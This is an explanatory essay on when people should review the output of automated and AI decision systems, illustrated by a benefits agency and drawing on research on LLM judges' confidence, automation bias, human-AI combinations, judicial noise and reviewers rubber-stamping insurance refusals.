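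They then tried the stricter rule on 570 new pairs from two difficult sets, on which Jev alone was right 76.1% of the time. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but had to send GPT-6 74% of the pairs to do so. On an easier set, the combination with a cutoff of 0.9 had sent on only 25% of the pairs and been slightly more accurate than GPT-6. A weak first model doesn't have to make the combination less accurate, but the second judge then has to decide most of the pairs.

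For some tasks, confidence was little or no help. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was the more elaborate one. Li and colleagues also asked Jev whether answers contained made-up content, without giving it a source to check them against. Jev agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.91. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.498, so confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the agency asks whether a claim is genuine but doesn't supply the employer's report, there may be no confidence cutoff that separates the good answers from the bad.

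### When the second judge is a person

In all these tests, the uncertain cases went to another model. How well confidence scores identify errors doesn't depend on who reviews the cases next, so that part of the results also applies to human review. In one test by Li and colleagues, a cutoff of 0.9 set aside 31.5% of 1,610 pairs, and these contained 85% of Jev's errors.

The combined accuracy doesn't carry over, because it depends on the second judge's accuracy on the cases it receives, which are harder than average. Across three of Li and colleagues' test sets, GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the items where Jev was confident but only 75.0% of the others. Some of the official answers were wrong, which affects both figures. An agency should not assume that caseworkers who get 95% of ordinary files right will do as well on the doubtful ones.

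GPT-6 also judged each pair without seeing Jev's verdict. A caseworker often sees the system's answer first, which may influence the decision. The agency could hide the answer until the caseworker has recorded an opinion. But GPT-6 had only the same text as Jev, while a caseworker can phone the employer for more information.

The two cases also differ in capacity. When 74% of the pairs needed a second judge, Li and colleagues paid for more computing. If the agency had to review the same share of 1,000 claims, its staff would face 740 files and 370 hours of work, almost four times what they can do.

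### Disagreement between runs as a warning sign

A language model that writes text may not provide a usable probability. The agency can instead run each claim through the model several times and send it to a caseworker if the answers differ. This finds many near-ties, where a different random draw would have changed the result.

Checking whether repeated answers agree can't reveal an error that recurs every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 additional sampled answers all have the same meaning. An agency that accepted every consistent answer would miss all of these errors.

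Confidence scores can help catch some of the errors that repeated runs miss. In the medical exam test by Freyer and colleagues, Luna Decisions gave the same valid answers in all three runs, and 137 of them were wrong, so comparing the runs would have flagged none of these errors. A confidence cutoff of 0.90 would have sent 292 of its 1,271 answers to a person, including 111 of the 137 wrong ones.

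Another check is to present the options in a different order. For Jev, this adds little to the confidence score. Li and colleagues found that reversing the order changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and on 92 of these its confidence was already below 0.9. The check is more useful for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was at least 90% confident in about half of the verdicts that changed.

Some errors are both consistent and confident, and a stronger model may share them. Jev gave 2,332 answers with a confidence of 1, and on all but two of them, Jev and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong. To find such errors, caseworkers have to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If the agency used 40 of its 200 monthly reviews for this and the error rate were 2%, it would find less than one error a month on average. It would need about a year to get even a rough estimate of the error rate, and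 40 fewer doubtful files would be checked each month.

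## The argument that a person must interpret the output

A confidence cutoff can tell the agency which files to send to a caseworker, but it doesn't explain why a caseworker should look at any of them. If caseworkers make more mistakes than the system does, their review could make the decisions worse. The argument for human interpretation has five premises:

1. The output answers a narrower question than the decision asks.
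2. Tests cover only the conditions in which somebody ran them.
3. Facts that matter to the decision can lie outside the input.
4. Setting a threshold trades one kind of error against another, which is a choice of values.
5. The agency owes the person affected its reasons, and someone who answers for the decision.

The conclusion is that a person should interpret the output in high-stakes cases before it takes effect. All five premises are at least partly true. But they support different amounts of review, and the evidence against human judgment is strong enough that nobody should take the conclusion for granted.

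### Interpreting one flag

Suppose the part-time worker declared $900 this month, her employer reported $1,350, and her claim scored 83. A caseworker who only has to confirm or cancel the flag, which is less work than interpreting it, will probably confirm it because the two amounts don't match.

The caseworker first has to know how strongly the flag suggests that the claim is wrong. Investigators found that 16 of the month's 50 flagged claims were wrong. The claimant's score is near the bottom of the flagged range, where flags are usually weaker evidence. Suppose 20 of the 50 claims scored 85 or lower, and only 4 of those were wrong. Her claim would then have about a 20% chance of being wrong, which is enough to justify asking her questions.

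The next step is to look for an innocent explanation. Her employer may pay her $450 every two weeks. Most months then have two paydays, but two months a year have three, which makes exactly $1,350. If the form asks for her usual monthly pay, $900 is the right answer. The employer might also have reported back pay, or entered another worker's hours under her name. Her payslips would help the caseworker tell these explanations apart.

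The caseworker also has to decide what evidence would justify stopping the payment, preferably before the payslips arrive, because someone who already suspects her may read an unclear payslip as proof. If w is the share of wrong claims that produce a certain result and c is the share of correct claims that do, then:

chance that her claim is wrong = 0.2 w / (0.2 w + 0.8 c)

With invented figures for w and c, the payslips could change the picture completely:

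| What the payslips show | Share of wrong claims (w) | Share of correct claims (c) | Chance that her claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pay on three paydays | 5% | 90% | 1% |
| Nothing clear | 25% | 8% | 44% |
| Hours she did not declare | 70% | 2% | 90% |

In the first case the caseworker can release the payment, and in the second she should phone the employer. Even if the claimant has undeclared hours, there is a one-in-ten chance that the claimant did nothing wrong, so the agency should let the claimant reply before it stops the payment.

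### A narrower question than the decision

The agency's model predicts whether an investigator would find an error in the claim. The decision to stop the payment also depends on how large the error is, whether the claimant made it on purpose, and how six weeks without income would affect her. Even a perfect prediction would not answer these questions, and the gap between what a model predicts and what the decision requires is wider when developers have trained the model on a proxy.

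*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two decisions that US judges make. In sentencing, a judge considers the risk that an offender will commit another crime, but also deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. The paper says it would be foolish to conclude that a good prediction of reoffending could improve sentences. In a bail hearing, the judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law this depends only on what the defendant would do if released. When the law reduces a decision to a prediction in this way, the output can answer the whole question, and the best predictor should arguably make the decision.

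To see how well judges predict, Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others. New York judges are allowed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, so the model predicted that risk. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants.

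This comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, whereas judges who ranked risk well would have jailed the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3 percentage points, starting with the defendants the model predicted to be riskiest.

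The researchers then simulated a policy that followed the model's ranking. It reduced missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail by 41.8% with no more missed dates. These figures are less certain, because the researchers had to use released defendants to estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved. However, the gains held under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges had and the model lacked. A version of the policy also reduced racial disparities in jailing. In national data on 151,461 felony defendants, where the model predicted new arrests as well as missed court dates, the corresponding gains were smaller but still large, at 18.8% and 24.5% respectively.

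For decisions like bail, this is about as strong as the evidence against the first premise could be, but few decisions are that narrow. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because it is narrow, and they still had to check whether the policy would increase violent crime or racial disparities. They expect courts to use such a model as an aid rather than let it decide. A benefits agency could include the size of an error or the hardship of a delay in its rule, but only if it has records of both and people have agreed how much each should count.

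### Conditions that nobody tested

If the agency tested its model on employees in one city, it has no measurements for self-employed people in another. It also lacks these measurements for its caseworkers, who may never have been tested. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times notes that "human-reviewed" indicates who took part but not what they checked. The article cites an analysis of 284 research papers on judging long AI-written texts. More than half of the papers didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed.

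People have one advantage in unfamiliar conditions. A classifier returns a score for any form that has the right fields, while a caseworker may notice that a form is unlike anything in the manual and ask a colleague. This works for a single strange file, but someone who sees one file at a time will almost never notice gradual changes.

If the share of flags that are right fell from 32% to 20%, a caseworker who handles ten flags a month would find about two wrong claims instead of three and would have no reason to suspect a problem. Over six months, the whole office would find about 60 instead of 96, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The limits of testing are therefore a better argument for counting results across the office than for having a person read every file.

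### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula, even if it is right about most professors on most nights. A formula based on past evenings would probably not include broken legs because they are so rare. In the benefits office, the equivalent might be a claimant whose employer went bankrupt yesterday, or who is in the hospital and can't answer letters.

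People who defend human judgment often cite Meehl's broken leg example, but his book is better known for the evidence against their position. It compares clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. About 20 studies had compared the two by 1954, and the formula did at least as well in all of them. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 later studies favored the clinician. The full analysis of those studies, which Grove and colleagues published in 2000, was a little less one-sided. Statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while clinical predictions were substantially better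 in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) described one of these comparisons in a review in *Science*. Lewis Goldberg had asked 29 judges to decide from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. His formula added three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracted two others, and compared the result with 45. The formula classified about 70% of the patients correctly, compared with about 55% to 67% for the judges. When judges later saw the formula's answer and could use or ignore it, they improved, but none did as well as the formula alone. Some cases do justify an exception to a formula, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that people who are free to make exceptions make too many.

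Kleinberg and colleagues object that the early studies comparing people with formulas largely ignored the selective labels problem and, to a lesser degree, goals other than the one the formula predicted. Dawes and his co-authors wanted people and formulas to use the same data. This is a fair test of how well people combine facts, but it can't show how well they find new ones, which is the point of the broken leg example.

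The bail study comes closer to testing that, because judges saw each defendant in court and the model did not. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts. Releasing defendants in the order of this second model's predictions produced much better results than the judges' real decisions. The second model should have done worse if the judges had departed from their usual pattern because they noticed something relevant, so most of what they noticed seems to have misled them.

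*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of bail judges in a large US city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. For each judge, the study estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of people, so that lenient judges didn't look unskilled just for releasing more. Overrides raised such misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

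The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar records, so the difference probably came from facts that weren't in the records. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had heard was arrested for a serious violent crime.

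Some people can therefore spot rare, decisive facts that a system doesn't account for, but an agency can't assume that its caseworkers can. It could require caseworkers to justify each override with a specific fact that someone else can check, such as "payslips show three paydays" rather than "she seemed honest on the phone". It could later compare the overrides with the results of full investigations.

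The agency's flags also differ from the predictions in these studies. Goldberg's formula gave the more likely answer, but most claims the agency flags are correct. The evidence that people are worse than formulas at combining facts is therefore a good reason to let the model choose which files to open, but it doesn't justify stopping a payment because of a flag.

### Choosing between errors

With a threshold of 80, the agency catches 16 wrong claims and flags 34 correct ones. A threshold of 85 would remove the 20 lowest-scoring flags, 4 of which were on wrong claims, so the agency would catch 12 wrong claims and flag 18 correct ones. The lower threshold is better only if catching one more wrong claim is worth needlessly flagging four more people.

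More generally, let M be the harm of missing a wrong claim, N the harm of a needless flag, and p the chance that a claim is wrong. Flagging does less harm than not flagging when p M > (1 − p) N, which means:

p > N / (N + M)

If M is four times N, the agency should flag every claim whose chance of being wrong, p, is more than 20%. If the two harms are equal, it should flag only claims where p is more than 50%. Testing can supply p but not the ratio of M to N. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise leave the trade-off between jail and crime to society's preferences. They report how much one changes when the other is held constant, because those results don't require weighing jail against crime.

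That doesn't mean a caseworker should make this choice for each claim. If one caseworker thinks a needless flag is a minor nuisance and another thinks it is a disaster, two claimants with identical files will be treated differently, and neither can find out why. In a similar example from the Hindustan Times article, reviewers disagree about whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or try to solve the problem first. The article argues that this is a question of business policy, and that an organization that leaves it to a vote among reviewers is avoiding its responsibility.

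This objection is right that people have to choose the threshold, but they should choose it once, in public, and for everyone. Individual circumstances still matter, since one claimant may lose her apartment because of a delay that barely affects another. But the agency can write many of these circumstances into the rule, for example by never stopping a payment in the week when rent is due.

### Reasons and someone to answer for them

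A claimant can use her payslips to dispute the statement "your employer reported $450 more than you declared", but she can't argue with a score of 83. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes this point about bail, citing Garrett and Rudin. It argues that people are always needed for recourse, including when the algorithm is wrong, when a case has unusual circumstances, and when a rule would be appropriate but the data about the person are incorrect.

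The same study gives a reason to doubt that human decisions are easier to explain. The researchers fitted many good models to each judge's bail decisions and looked for cases that every model got wrong, which made up between 2% and 33% of a judge's cases. They set those cases aside and tried to describe the rest with a small decision tree, a sequence of up to five questions about facts such as the defendant's age and pending cases. The trees matched 75% to 100% of these decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 judges. Most judges were predictable much of the time, but in some cases none of the good models matched their decision. The researchers attribute those cases to noise. Some may have been real broken-leg cases, since court records don't contain everything a judge hears. Either way, a published rule would tell defendants more about what to expect.

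A human decision-maker may also feel less accountable when a machine is involved. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if they followed the algorithm's recommendation. Similarly, a caseworker could defend stopping a payment by saying that the system had flagged it, while the system's developer could say that the caseworker made the decision.

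The caseworker therefore has to do more than put their name on the letter. They need time to look into the file and the power to release the payment, and they have to write down a reason based on the facts of the claim, not the score. The claimant needs this review and the reason before the payment stops, because winning an appeal six weeks later doesn't undo an eviction. But people whose claims the agency pays in full and on time have little need for reasons, so this premise supports review of the decisions that go against someone.

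### How much human judgment varies

Caseworkers have a repeatability problem of their own. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on what the book means for cancer treatment, gives their formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

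Level noise means some people are stricter than others overall. Pattern noise means they react differently to particular cases. For example, one caseworker may be hard on the self-employed and another on people with lodgers. Pattern noise includes occasion noise, where the same person decides differently when tired or short of time. If caseworkers scored claims by hand with a level noise of 6 points and a pattern noise of 8, the system noise would be 10 points.

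The book's best-known evidence comes from an insurance company. In remarks that Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) reprints, Kahneman describes how about 50 specialists set a price for the same realistic cases, which involved insuring financial firms against fraud. Collins explains how the researchers calculated noise from pairs of people:

noise = difference between the two prices / average of the two prices

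Prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200, which is 67% of their $300 average. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% for the underwriters, who set prices, and 43% for the adjusters, who decide how much to pay on claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, mentions a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

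These figures compare different people. Studies that give the same person the same case twice have found less variation, though the amount depends on the task:

- In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability of a 4-point cervical artery dissection*, five raters used a checklist to decide which of 40 patients, some of them simulated, to refer for a possible tear in a neck artery. The raters repeated between 75% and 98% of their own decisions in a second round.
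- Participants in *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* labeled the opinions expressed in 72 sentences and did so again a week later. They gave the same label about 80% of the time with minimal instructions and 77% with detailed ones.
- Experts in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* estimated whether patients who died after doctors withdrew life support might have recovered. In 34 repeated assessments, the median change was zero, although different experts often disagreed about the same patient.

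If caseworkers repeated 80% of their decisions, a second reading of the 50 flagged files would change about 10 outcomes, and giving the files to different caseworkers would probably change more. Better instructions didn't help in the labeling study, and discussion may not help either. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, estimates by wildlife disease experts differed by 95% to 151% on average, and similar differences remained after the experts discussed them.

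A fixed formula is much more repeatable than a person, but a language model may not be. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two older models comparing pairs of answers at temperature 1 changed about 14% of their verdicts when rerun. A repeatable formula can also be consistently wrong, as in the Robodebt scheme.

Most of these studies also asked people to judge a fixed set of facts without letting them ask questions. Two caseworkers who disagree about whether $1,350 looks suspicious may agree after seeing payslips with three paydays. Fact-finding may therefore be less noisy than estimating, though none of these studies measured this. Where judgment is unavoidable, the agency can have two caseworkers decide separately. If their errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces the noise by about 29%, but it doubles the work.

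### Three conclusions that people confuse

"A person should interpret the output" can mean that a person reviews every case, that a person reviews some cases, or that people set the rule and audit its results. The premises don't support all three equally:

| Premise | What it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The output answers a narrower question | Review before any serious action | A flag can justify questions without justifying a stopped payment |
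| Tests cover only tested conditions | Audits, and review of unfamiliar cases | Gradual changes appear in totals, not in single files |
| Facts can lie outside the input | Review of every case in principle, of some in practice | The system can't tell which files lack a crucial fact |
| A threshold is a choice of values | People setting the rule | The choice should be the same for everyone |
| The agency owes reasons and an answerable person | Review of decisions against someone | Those who lose something need to be able to reply |

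Only the broken-leg argument supports reviewing every case. A confidence score is based on the system's input, so it can't identify files where an important fact is missing from that input. But at half an hour per file, reviewing 1,000 claims would take 500 hours, and the agency has 100. Caseworkers would spend 475 of the 500 hours looking for 4 wrong claims among the 950 unflagged ones. The evidence on overrides also suggests that many of the exceptions they identified would be mistaken.

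Claimants can do part of this work, because they usually know the unusual facts about their own cases. Before stopping a payment, the agency can write to the claimant, describe what doesn't match, and ask why. A caseworker would then interpret all 50 flags. Even at two hours per file, which leaves time for phone calls and payslips, this would take 100 hours. However, the agency would keep paying the 16 wrong claims for a few more weeks and might not recover all of the money.

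The case against individual review is strongest for decisions like bail, where the law asks only for a prediction, researchers have measured the results, and most people who override the algorithm do worse than it does. People would still have to choose the threshold, check the data and hear appeals. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right everywhere, because a policy's effect depends on how well the people involved judge cases. An agency could therefore record each caseworker's overrides and require those whose overrides usually turn out to be wrong to get a second opinion.

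## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A human reviewer may be unable to correct errors. Suppose one caseworker gets all 50 of the month's flagged files at four in the afternoon, and the letters go out at five. She has 72 seconds per file. Her screen shows the score but not the employer's report, and nobody has told her that most flagged claims are correct. She also needs a supervisor's signature to release a payment. The agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every letter, but the part-time worker would still lose her payment.

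This caseworker lacks time, information, competence and authority. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary that lists similar conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions should specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse it.

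A reviewer may also have the authority to override an AI system but face extra work or legal risk for using it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool has flagged as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the tool is right, liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. The benefits agency would create the same imbalance if a caseworker could confirm a flag with one click but had to write a paragraph to cancel it. The agency should ask for a written reason either way.

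### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even a capable reviewer makes two kinds of mistake, missing some of the system's errors and overturning some of its correct answers. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct answers. The result depends on how often the system is wrong:

| System's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
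|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 4.8% | 48 | 19 | 19 | 48 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |

With e for the system's error rate, c for the share of errors that reviewers catch, and w for the share of correct answers that they wrongly overturn, review reduces the number of errors when c e > w (1 − e), which means:

e > w / (w + c) = 0.02 / 0.42 ≈ 4.8%

Below that rate, review does more harm than good if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The benefits system was wrong about 3.8% of claims. If these reviewers checked all 1,000 claims, they would correct about 15 errors and add about 19, leaving more errors than before. If they checked only the 50 flagged claims, 34 of which the system had decided wrongly, they would correct about 14 errors and probably add none.

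Wrongly overturning a correct answer and leaving an error in place rarely do equal harm. If the first does a quarter as much harm as the second, the break-even rate falls to 1.2%. If it does four times as much, the rate rises to about 17%. The break-even rate also depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. When both mistakes do equal harm, it is 9.1% for reviewers who catch 20% of errors and 2.6% for those who catch 75%. Catch rates in experiments have spanned this whole range.

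### People, AI and the two combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review.

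The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

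Both results can be true because the AI was often better than the people. In those cases, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions among fixed options (g = −0.27), while the effect on creating content was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

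These results are less discouraging for human review than they look. An agency often doesn't know in advance whether its system or its caseworkers are better, so it may not be able to choose the better one. The experiments also usually gave people a fixed set of facts, so they couldn't, for example, phone an employer. Still, the results undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system can only make it safer.

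Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes. AI agents did almost all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. The results are still useful evidence that the problem persisted when the models improved.

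In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had physicians diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access evidently ignored or failed to elicit much of the useful information it could have provided.

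### Automation bias

Reviewers can also trust a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls an error of commission, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, which it calls an error of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops a flagged payment even though the payslips explain the mismatch. She makes an error of omission if she approves an unflagged claim without noticing that the claimant has listed the same child twice.

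*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
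|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers gave the correct rating in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. For the break-even formula, the three groups caught roughly 20%, 25% and 46% of the errors. These figures may not apply in a clinic, because no real AI was involved and suggestions are rarely wrong as often as 30% of the time. Frequent errors might make readers suspicious, in which case rarer ones would be even harder to catch. The comparison also includes no readings made without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones.

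*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measures the effects of correct and incorrect AI feedback separately. Participants first interpreted X-ray images on their own, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas behind it. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points, or 9.6 points among students. If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, the feedback would help on average unless the AI was wrong in more than about 74% of cases (13.4 / (13.4 + 4.8)). People can therefore show automation bias and still benefit from the system overall. But an average gain can hide an important loss, as it did for students, whom the feedback made more accurate overall but 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease.

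*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same two-sided effect in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check. A caseworker at the benefits agency is therefore more likely to accept a bare score of 83 than a statement she can check against the payslips, such as that the employer reported $450 more than the claimant declared.

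In real practice, reviewers sometimes catch most errors. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, so they caught a far larger share of errors than the radiologists did. This may be partly because a trained reader can check an electrocardiogram quickly. Even so, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

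*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another real-world trial, in which some patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. Researchers checked whether the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it shows little about whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. The notes could also look alike if the doctors mostly ignored the chatbot or if its assessments matched what they would have written anyway.

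### Where the combination did better

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both combinations could have beaten the AI alone. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. Those who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI, so they do it at the wrong times.

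Breast cancer screening is the best-known success outside the laboratory. Hernström and colleagues published results from Sweden's MASAI trial in 2025. More than 105,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms.

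Unlike in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI in this trial was a real product working at its actual accuracy, the readers were specialists in a task they did every day, and the AI was used mainly to decide where a second reader would be most useful. A radiologist still examined every image. The trial shows that AI improved a screening program, but because it did not test the AI alone, it does not show that radiologists and AI together did better than either would have alone. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused symptoms.

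Other evidence points toward dividing the work between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which each handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on chest images, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with an AI second reader. Specialists who miss a faint sign of a collapsed lung can often confirm it once somebody points to it, which is much easier than checking a verdict with no visible basis.

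If the agency divided the work, the model would choose files and list the figures that don't match, and the caseworker would find out why.

### Loss of skill

A review process that works at first may stop working after a few years. Reviewers who rarely do the task themselves may lose the ability to notice the system's errors, and new staff may never develop that ability.

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study included about 1,400 patients, and the true drop was probably between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

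This was a single before-and-after comparison rather than a randomized trial, so it can't show that using AI caused the loss. The patients, the workload or the reasons for not using AI on a particular day may also have changed. Nor can it show whether practice without AI would restore the skill. The doctors were already very experienced, which makes the result more worrying if it is right.

A second effect concerns attention more than skill. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. They also became worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. This should concern an agency that judges its system by how quickly caseworkers close files, because caseworkers who became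 more trusting and less careful would appear more productive.

A hospital can measure the loss by having staff handle some cases without AI and comparing results over time. The benefits agency could have caseworkers assess 20 random files a month without a score or a flag, then compare their answers with full investigations. Since only about 2% of claims are wrong, the agency would also have to include old files with known errors to learn whether caseworkers can still find errors.

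### Bulk approval in health insurance

In health insurance, the reviewer is often a doctor employed by the insurer, who has to approve the refusal to pay for a treatment. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. A computer program had picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

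At that speed, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. The benefits agency's caseworkers would review 200 files in that time. Cigna disputed the report and said the program sped up payments for routine, low-cost tests after patients had already received them. Cigna's reply answers the charge that the program blocked treatment, but not the objection that nobody had read the files. The program compared codes with a list and used no machine learning, but reviewers can sign without reading under any system if signing takes less effort than checking.

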